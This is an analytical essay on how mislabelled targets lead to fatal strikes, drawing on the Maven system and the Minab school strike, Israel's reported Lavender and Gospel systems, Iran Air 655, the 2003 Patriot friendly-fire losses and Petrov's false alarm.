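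The comparison with people shows that analysts also made mistakes, on about one object in six, but it assumes that an analyst was available. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones sometimes collected footage around the clock that nobody reviewed. For that footage, the alternative to a classifier with 60% accuracy was no analysis, so the classifier could still help if someone checked what it found.

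Earlier figures for Maven are out of date, and they disagree. Its first software went into the field in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that after a week of combat trials the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports much worse results from the early software in Somalia. Special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them make some use of it, but more than half its detections were still wrong. Both accounts could be accurate, because the places differed and a program may recognise most of the objects it is tested on while most of its alarms in the field are false, as in the radar example.

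The software has changed since then. Manson reports that in 2022 it was at first poor at recognising tanks in the Ukrainian snow, and that engineers retrained it overnight on new satellite images. The 60% figure may therefore be too low for the current models. In May 2024 Vice Admiral Whitworth, whose agency was responsible for Maven's image recognition, claimed that its models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. He may have been referring to newer models or easier tasks than those behind the 60% figure. Nadibaidze and colleagues report his claim but give no test results to support it.

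No newer public figure has replaced the 60%. CSIS says the performance of the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays detections and other data, has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. But that assessment measured productivity, finding that about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir, the main contractor, declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran. An army has good reasons to hide which objects its software misses, but the secrecy leaves outsiders with no grounds for accepting either a claim of high accuracy or the old 60% as a description of Maven today.

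Higher output makes the error rate more important. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At an invented error rate of 5%, wrong proposals would rise from 50 to 250 a day. The error rate might also rise, since analysts presumably propose the clearest targets first, and the base rate falls as they work down the list.

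Even a perfect score for recognising objects would not show whether judgements that those objects are hostile are correct. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If Barakat is right, the judgement that the vehicle was hostile was false, but an accuracy test would still count the detection as a success because there was a vehicle.

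Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The headline's rise in civilian deaths is weaker evidence that Maven made things worse, because the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. Data that could separate these effects, such as the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided, are still classified, according to the version of Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) published by the monitoring group Airwars.

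Accuracy tests also miss errors in the databases that analysts combine with imagery. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Military Times reports that sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. An image classifier could have correctly identified a building at those coordinates without correcting the old entry that listed it as military.

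## How a label leads to a planned strike

Many people handled the old entry for the school in Minab before it became coordinates for a missile, and any of them might have stopped it. Unlike an officer with a radar contact, someone planning a strike can order a new image, call the analyst who wrote the entry, or leave the site off the list for a week. A wrong label that goes uncorrected through planning therefore needs more explanation than one missed in two minutes at a radar display. Much of the explanation is that people leave out information when they pass a file on.

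### From database entry to approved target

A fixed site usually gets its label when an analyst studies imagery, intercepted messages or informants' reports and types an entry into a database. The American armed forces rely mainly on the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, described in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged it "unable to meet current needs". A more automated replacement called MARS now runs alongside it but is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists.

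Keeping both lists in one database makes them less useful as a check on each other. A no-strike list protects a school only if someone has entered it as a school, and an analyst who has recorded the building as a naval facility has no reason to do that. A planner who then checks the no-strike list will not find the building, and may take its absence as confirmation that the label is correct.

The analyst's doubt usually disappears first. Someone who thinks a building is probably a barracks still has to pick a category, and later readers see the category without the "probably". As the entry gets older, it still looks the same. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some American target data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the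 intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there. The critical ones took more than a year, even with new satellite images.

At nomination, staff propose sites whose destruction would serve the commander's aims. They have to know what a site does and where it is, but they can make a good case for striking a naval headquarters without asking who first identified it as one, so they tend to stop tracking where the label came from. Discussion also shifts to how much a strike on the enemy's navy would help, and a planner can judge that well while being wrong about what the building is.

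Target vetting checks that the intelligence is accurate and current, and is supposed to bring back the date, source and doubts that the label left out. Under the doctrine that Bloomberg's reporters saw, it is an "optional process" that the joint force commander may start once a target list exists. Officials then look at new imagery and at any disagreement over what the target is. But they can weigh a dissenting note only if they can find it, and at least two systems where analysts record remarks about imagery have had no link to the official targeting database. The doctrine states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged".

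Lawyers and collateral-damage specialists review the target next, and both start from its label. A lawyer asks whether the site, as described in the file, is a lawful target. The specialists estimate how many civilians a weapon would kill or injure, mostly by looking at what stands around the target. If the file lists a school as a naval building, they may count the families in nearby houses but treat everyone inside the school as military. This kind of review therefore works much better for a school near the target than for one mislabeled as the target. No outlet has reported what the estimate for Minab contained.

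The commander finally receives a list with names, weapons, timings and expected harm. A site's presence on the list suggests that several competent people have agreed about it, though they may not have. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a wrong label. If each investigates the site independently, an error gets past all five about 3% of the time (one in 32). If all five read the same file and would notice or miss the same things, an error gets past them half the time, and the last four reviews add confidence without catching any more errors.

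### What the Maven Smart System adds

The US military now does much of this work on one platform, the Maven Smart System, which draws on intelligence feeds, maps and databases and shows the result on a shared map. CSIS cites a count of 179 data sources for the version used in 2024 by US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is even roughly right, merging the feeds was worth doing, whatever one thinks of the rest of the system.

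Users can also find a target and order a strike on it within the platform. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. A user can select the box and have the software propose aircraft or other weapons, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effect. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow, but it meant that a person saw the detection at every transfer.

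Language models came later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles satellite imagery, told Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. The tools have run on Anthropic's Claude, though the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over its terms of use. According to Military Times, Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

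Drafting legal justifications seems the most likely of these functions to hide an old mistake. A model that writes from the file will explain, perhaps correctly, why a naval headquarters is a lawful target, and the argument will read just as well if nobody has checked the building in ten years. To catch the mistake, a lawyer with hundreds of these drafts to review has to check the underlying record, and a well-written draft gives the lawyer little reason to do so.

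Merged data can keep the date and source of each record. Software can sort a thousand entries by age in a moment, which no staff working from printouts could do, and it can block entries that nobody has checked since a given year. Whether it does either depends on what its buyers asked for. A shared map can just as easily display a ten-year-old entry beside live drone video without showing a hurried user that the entry is old.

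*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials have spoken openly of the Pentagon's reliance on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to draw up proposed target lists and compare them with an operation's objectives. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab told Bloomberg that Maven had condensed much of that work into minutes.

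A staff could spend the hours it saves on checking targets, but a commander who gets a list in minutes may ask for a longer one instead. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour's fresh look would occupy about 14 analysts for six 12-hour days, which a superpower planning a war could manage. The one-hour figure is invented, and the North Korean effort suggests it is probably too low where new imagery is needed. Trained people are also scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

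### The school in Minab

Almost everything outsiders know about the American decisions behind the Minab strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and a few other outlets. The physical history of the site is much better established, because anyone can buy satellite images.

Images from 2013 show the building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Sofokleous10's *Με δεδομένα που δεν είχαν ενημερωθεί πάνω από 10 χρόνια* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes a 2018 picture showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters found that the school had also kept a public website for years, in an investigation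 published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets, and the note never reached a commander. According to the Los Angeles Times, The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody changed its entry.

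According to the New York Times, targeting officials were working from imagery that was seven years old. It would date from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch were already there. If both reports are accurate, anyone checking the old pictures to see whether the building was a school could have recognized it as one. The failure people usually cite, not taking new pictures, may therefore not fully explain the mistake. By this stage people were probably looking at the pictures to find a naval facility rather than to decide whether there was one.

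As war approached, analysts could not update every record. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises CNN's finding that they began with mobile and more threatening targets and left fixed sites for later. This order was sensible for updating locations, since missile launchers move and buildings do not, but poor for updating identities, since a building can become a school.

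CNN's three sources also said that the system for developing targets displayed warnings that some records relied on years-old information and needed rechecking, and that a site with such a warning could go on the strike list only if a senior officer approved it. Senior commanders approved some of these sites, including the school. Two of the sources attributed the approvals to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and said this contributed directly to the strike.

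Bloomberg's account of the last days of February fits this. Officials involved in the inquiry said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The site was still classified as an IRGC facility when it was entered into Maven, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. According to The New Indian Express's retelling of the Bloomberg report, confidence in the military classification stayed high at every later stage of review.

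It is unclear whether anyone formally vetted the target. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that Centcom vetted targets before the operation, but The Decoder notes in its summary of the same article that nobody has established whether Centcom began the optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip that process for the opening day of a campaign. Either the commander skipped a step that professionals regard as essential, or the officials who carried it out looked for new imagery and disagreements and missed both. The second possibility is in some ways more worrying, because it would mean that requiring vetting for every target would not have saved the school.

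Missiles struck the school on the morning of 28 February. Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three missiles on the compound and between 170 and 264 pupils present. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building itself was on an American target list, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). This makes it unlikely that the school was hit by a stray missile aimed at the base next door.

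The death toll remains unsettled. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, when the American government had confirmed no figure, a critic of the Iranian government told Fox News that every number came from Iranian official sources, as reported in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Amnesty's later count weakens that objection, but it is still lower than the official Iranian toll.

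### What the inquiry has and has not made public

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, officials told Bloomberg. Within days, two officials told Reuters that military investigators thought so too (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, then appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The general's report went in for review in April, and by September officials said it had been nearly complete for several months.

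The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike has not been published. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. That requirement would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains, as it did in October, that the investigation is still going on. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike among the things the Pentagon had not explained.

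A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. According to the Los Angeles Times, it found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, and that its 18-page report is not binding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", but she did not say how the school came to be on the list.

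### Old records, software, staff cuts or haste

The inquiry has not been published, and people have offered four main explanations for the strike. Most of them disagree about which failure mattered most. Many of the articles that seem to confirm one of these explanations retell reporting by Bloomberg or CNN. Ten such articles provide about as much evidence as one, just as a relayed radar label is not a second observation. Bloomberg's and CNN's sources may also overlap.

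Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blame human record-keeping. They say analysts overlooked small changes in satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They also say an AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake. The failure in record-keeping is hard to dispute, since every version of the story begins with a wrong entry, but the claim about AI is speculative. A program might well have spotted the football pitch, but only if someone had run it on old entries that everybody believed were settled.

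The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* also cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that no chatbot appears to have played a decisive part in choosing the target. Most of Maven has nothing to do with chatbots, so neither finding rules out that other parts of the platform contributed to the strike.

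Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error in Minab. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

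Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can both be true. If the contract never required Maven to look for outdated records, the software worked as agreed, but a staff officer who assumed it looked for them would still have sent the file on with one fewer check than he believed. After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The new function suggests that the check was technically possible and that Maven had either lacked it or done it less well, though building it is not an admission of fault.

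Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg's officials describe people who wrongly relied on software to warn them, whereas CNN's sources describe software that did give warnings, which senior officers overrode. The most likely explanation, which only the unpublished report could confirm or rule out, is that the accounts describe different people looking at different screens. An officer would have approved an old record despite the warning, and the record would then have gone to staff who saw an approved target and assumed that any problem would have come up. If so, the warning appeared once and then disappeared, when it should have stayed attached to the site all the way to the commander who ordered the strike.

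Critics of Hegseth stress his cuts to the teams that advise commanders on civilian harm. The Pentagon had built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. Hegseth cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on Centcom's team looked at the Minab site. Such a review was optional but had become routine, and the officials attributed its absence partly to the lack of staff and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. These specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, so they were perhaps the only reviewers who would not have started from the naval label. But Bloomberg found it unclear whether they would have questioned the site, and ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days.

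The remaining explanation is pressure from above. The administration wanted a very large opening strike, and if CNN's sources are right, senior officers knew that some records were old and went ahead. There was a military argument for speed. Planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and each day of further checking would have given the Iranians time to disperse or to strike first. But this argument applies much less to any single building than to the campaign as a whole. Leaving one naval facility with an old entry off the first day's list would have weakened the attack very little, and the officers knew from the warning which sites to delay.

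Of the four failures, only the wrong entry was necessary for the strike, since planners who knew that the building was a school would presumably not have proposed it. The other three help explain why nobody caught the error. Preliminary findings in March left open why officers used outdated information and who failed to verify it, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The later leaks explain fairly well why officers used the information, but reveal almost nothing about who failed to verify it. If CNN's report is correct, the overridden warning was the most avoidable failure, because someone with the power to act on it had seen the doubt on screen.

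### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Two Israeli systems raise a different problem, in which the people using a label reportedly knew how often it was wrong. Most public information about the systems comes from two articles by the journalist Yuval Abraham, *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) and *'Lavender'* (2024), written for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. For the second, he interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and who spoke anonymously. No outsider has inspected either system.

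Gospel labels buildings and other structures that militants are thought to use, and proposes them as targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged using it to produce targets quickly, but says a human analyst must also identify targets independently, and that the aim is for the analyst's findings to match the machine's recommendation.

Lavender labels people as suspected militants. According to Abraham's sources, it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff had checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found about 90% of the labels correct. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a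 strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

Israel's military rejects this description. It says it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denies that it is a list of people approved for attack, and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Part of the dispute may be about words, since a database that combines several sources into a score could fit both descriptions. The disagreement over what analysts did is factual. The rule is not evidence that analysts followed it under pressure, and the accounts of six anonymous officers are too few to establish how the whole army behaved.

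If the officers are right, and the 10% means that one in ten marked people was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. At 20 seconds per person, one analyst could review the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour per person, the review would take one analyst more than 18 working years.

Such a short check, which only confirms that the target is a man, also misses any man marked by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lavender marks 1,000 people, that 100 of them are not militants, and that ten of those 100 are women. Rejecting every woman removes ten errors and leaves 90 among 990 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9%. A man marked because he had inherited a militant's old phone would still pass. To catch that mistake, the analyst would need to find out why the program had marked him,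 which takes more than 20 seconds.

The label in Minab was wrong because a fact had changed, and one look at a recent photograph would probably have corrected it. Nobody in the chain is known to have wanted, or knowingly accepted, a strike on a school. Lavender's reported errors, by contrast, came from its method, so fresher data would not have stopped them. Photographs could not have exposed them either, because membership of an armed group is not visible from the air. The officers also describe a decision, made with the error rate known, to tolerate one wrong label in ten. Better record-keeping would not address that decision, which someone would have to defend or reverse on its merits.

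Whoever checked Lavender's sample tried to find out how often the labels were wrong, but no outlet has reported a similar test of the American target records. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon counted 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks of the war, and CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. If only one entry in 500 was wrong, another invented figure, 26 of those targets would be mistakes. If commanders approved old records without measuring how many were out of date, they also accepted an unknown error rate.

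## How a label leads to a shot within minutes

Unlike the planners of a strike, an air-defence crew cannot postpone a doubtful case, because the contact keeps approaching. An airliner climbing at 380 knots covers about six nautical miles a minute, and missiles leave much less time. Waiting usually improves the evidence, since the contact may turn away or answer the radio. But it also lets an attacker come within range, and at some point the ship's missiles can no longer stop it. If the crew has mislabelled an attacker as friendly, holding fire can get them killed. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet approach in the Persian Gulf and did not shoot. The jet fired two missiles, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors.

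### What the operator sees and who does what

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the control room of USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system. Four large screens showed each track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could attach a typed tag of up to 24 characters. The large screens could not show live altitude. Operators had to select a track to read its altitude, speed, range and IFF replies as numbers on a smaller display. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, they had to compare its altitude with the figure from some seconds earlier.

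To fire the Vincennes's long-range missiles manually, an officer gave the order to engage, a missile operator asked him to confirm it and pressed an authorisation button, and the captain turned a key. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets criteria the crew entered in advance, such as speed, height and direction, unless someone notices a mistake in time to stop it. Some systems also have settings in between, in which the software prepares the shot and waits for consent.

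One ship can use different modes for different weapons. The Vincennes had one of its short-range guns, a last defence against incoming missiles, in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, while its own long-range missiles stayed under manual control.

### Iran Air 655: what Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, from an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The ship's radar detected the plane almost at once, 47 miles away. About seven minutes later a missile hit the plane, killing some 290 people.

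As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator followed a standing instruction and first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", so the crew presumed it hostile before they had any real evidence. About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor saw a military IFF code on a separate device, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" onto the large screen.

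The code probably came from a different aircraft. The device accepted replies only from a chosen distance. The supervisor had set it to cover the Bandar Abbas area and apparently did not change it as the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas may have answered. The main Aegis computers, which tie every IFF reply to a track, never recorded a military code from the airliner. Another operator queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, which airliners give, though Iranian military aircraft sometimes gave it too.

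| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF replies | Mode III code 6760 only | Military code 1100, and Mode III code 6675 |
| Height at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Aircraft type | None, since Aegis could not identify types | F-14 fighter |

Nobody has fully explained the altitude error. General George Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's findings, accepted a medical team's suggestion that stress was responsible. On this view, an operator who was already sure that a fighter was attacking misread the numbers to fit that belief. Fogarty's timeline contains another possible clue. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131. About two minutes before the shot, an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Anyone who mistook that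 aircraft's data for the airliner's would have read a speed very close to the crew's wrong figure, but there is no proof that anyone made this mistake.

The senior air-defence officer passed the reports of a descent to the captain, Will Rogers, as fact. The officer could have read the correct height on his own console, and he had about 100 seconds to do so. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data had meant nothing to him.

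Others judged the aircraft more accurately. One man on the Vincennes jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, 18 miles away, two men thought it was a pilgrimage flight and the captain judged it no threat. That captain had an easier task because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

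The crew also gave too much weight to the pilot's silence. The Vincennes called him on a military frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and on the civil emergency frequency, where it addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by course, speed and position. Only the last civil warning, which Sides sent about a minute before the launch, gave the code 6760, which the pilot could have recognised as his own. The crew's experience was also misleading, because American ships had rarely needed to challenge airliners even though airliners were common. Over the previous month, ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges went to airliners. Yet in one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre.

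The senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, and Crist said the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the errors probably changed nothing. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

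If Crowe is right, the rules were more at fault than the people, because they required an airliner to prove within minutes that it was harmless. But Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, and then waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He might have waited longer if his crew had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing. The American military investigated itself without the flight recorder or other evidence from Iran, but its technical findings are easier to believe because they contradict what its own crew reported.

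### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Iraq, the wrong labels came from the software. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in March and April 2003, killing three airmen (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*). One was Lieutenant Nathan White, the F/A-18's pilot (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a Pentagon advisory body, found that Patriot had classified friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Tornado was the aircraft mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

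The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no orders to defend against aircraft. The two aircraft received missile labels, the only ones that would normally have led a crew to fire. Restricting a system to missile targets does little to protect pilots if the system misidentifies their aircraft as missiles.

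IFF should have caught both errors. The Board found that Mode 4, the military version then in use, had performed very poorly. Exercises had shown the same weakness before the war, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Other radars might have recognised the tracks as aircraft, but the links between systems were too weak for batteries to rely on. The Board described a Patriot battery as potentially "very much alone", sometimes with a poor connection even to its own battalion headquarters.

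The operating mode made these failures more dangerous. The Board called the procedure "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to discuss each track, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The resulting deaths illustrate the base-rate problem from the invented radar example. The two wrong shots amount to only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets in the Board's account, or 18%, were friendly.

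The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. It also judged that the system would probably have reclassified the track if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting meant risking that the apparent missile was real, and the crew had no reliable second source to check. They could not see from the display that the classification criteria were too broad for airspace full of friendly aircraft, a problem that the people who set the criteria had far more time to consider.

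In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked his aircraft first, so one misidentification may have led to the other. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, improving the shared picture and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. It also wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths.

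### Three American jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, just after 7 a.m. local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. In the first official account, quoted in JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026), US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and described active combat with attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Many people assumed a missile battery on the ground had fired.

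The Wall Street Journal soon published a different version, in which sources said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the three jets. The Journal cited three people familiar with the inquiry's first findings, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary which adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, reports that people familiar with the incident also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, because a country's air defences can include its fighters and Central Command had not named the weapon.

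The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) relays the Journal's account that an Iranian drone had recently killed six American troops at a Kuwaiti port, and that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar showed the jets flying towards them. Antena 3 (2026), a Romanian broadcaster, adds that the Kuwaitis declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. This is the most important detail for the history of the label, but also the least secure, because Antena 3 got it third-hand from another outlet's summary.

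No inquiry result was public by late September. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, cites congressional data that attribute three of the campaign's four F-15E losses to friendly fire. He also cites experts who concluded from images that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the three jets. But public information had still not explained the misidentification.

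We therefore cannot tell whether software, a ground controller or the pilot produced the hostile label, or whether anyone received an IFF reply. If a fighter pilot fired, he may have had options that a missile battery lacks, such as asking a controller to check the track with the Americans, or flying closer in daylight to look. But approaching an armed enemy is dangerous, and nobody has published how much time he had. Speed would have helped to distinguish an F-15 from a slow attack drone, but not from an Iranian fighter. Three hits on one formation suggest that a single judgement about identity covered all three aircraft.

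### Petrov and the false missile warning

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system, Stanislav Petrov's, is also the least documented. The Soviet Union kept it secret, no official inquiry is public, and most details come from interviews Petrov gave after the Cold War.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring a new satellite system designed to detect American missile launches. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the alarm as highly reliable. Petrov could not fire anything himself, but he had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. They needed an answer within minutes because a missile would take about half an hour to arrive. He reported that it was a false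 alarm. The system had apparently misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile flames.

Here the label was wrong and the display made it look more certain than it was. Petrov later said he doubted it partly because he knew engineers had rushed the system into service, and partly because ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although missiles that far away might not yet have risen into the radars' view. His main reason was that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and the system showed only five. If, to use invented figures, one real attack in 100 began with five missiles and one malfunction in five showed that number, the number of missiles alone would favour a malfunction by 20 to 1. The system's reliability rating did not account for how an enemy would plausibly behave.

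Petrov also said that he had been far from certain, but his possible mistakes were very unequal. If he dismissed a real attack, his country would lose some minutes of warning, whereas confirming a false one might help to start a nuclear war. Rogers faced almost the opposite choice, because his own ship would suffer first if he wrongly held fire. Petrov's success does not show that operators should generally distrust alarms. He is famous because he was right, and an officer who used the same reasoning during a small but real attack would have produced a false friend.

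### Has air defence lowered the standard of human control?

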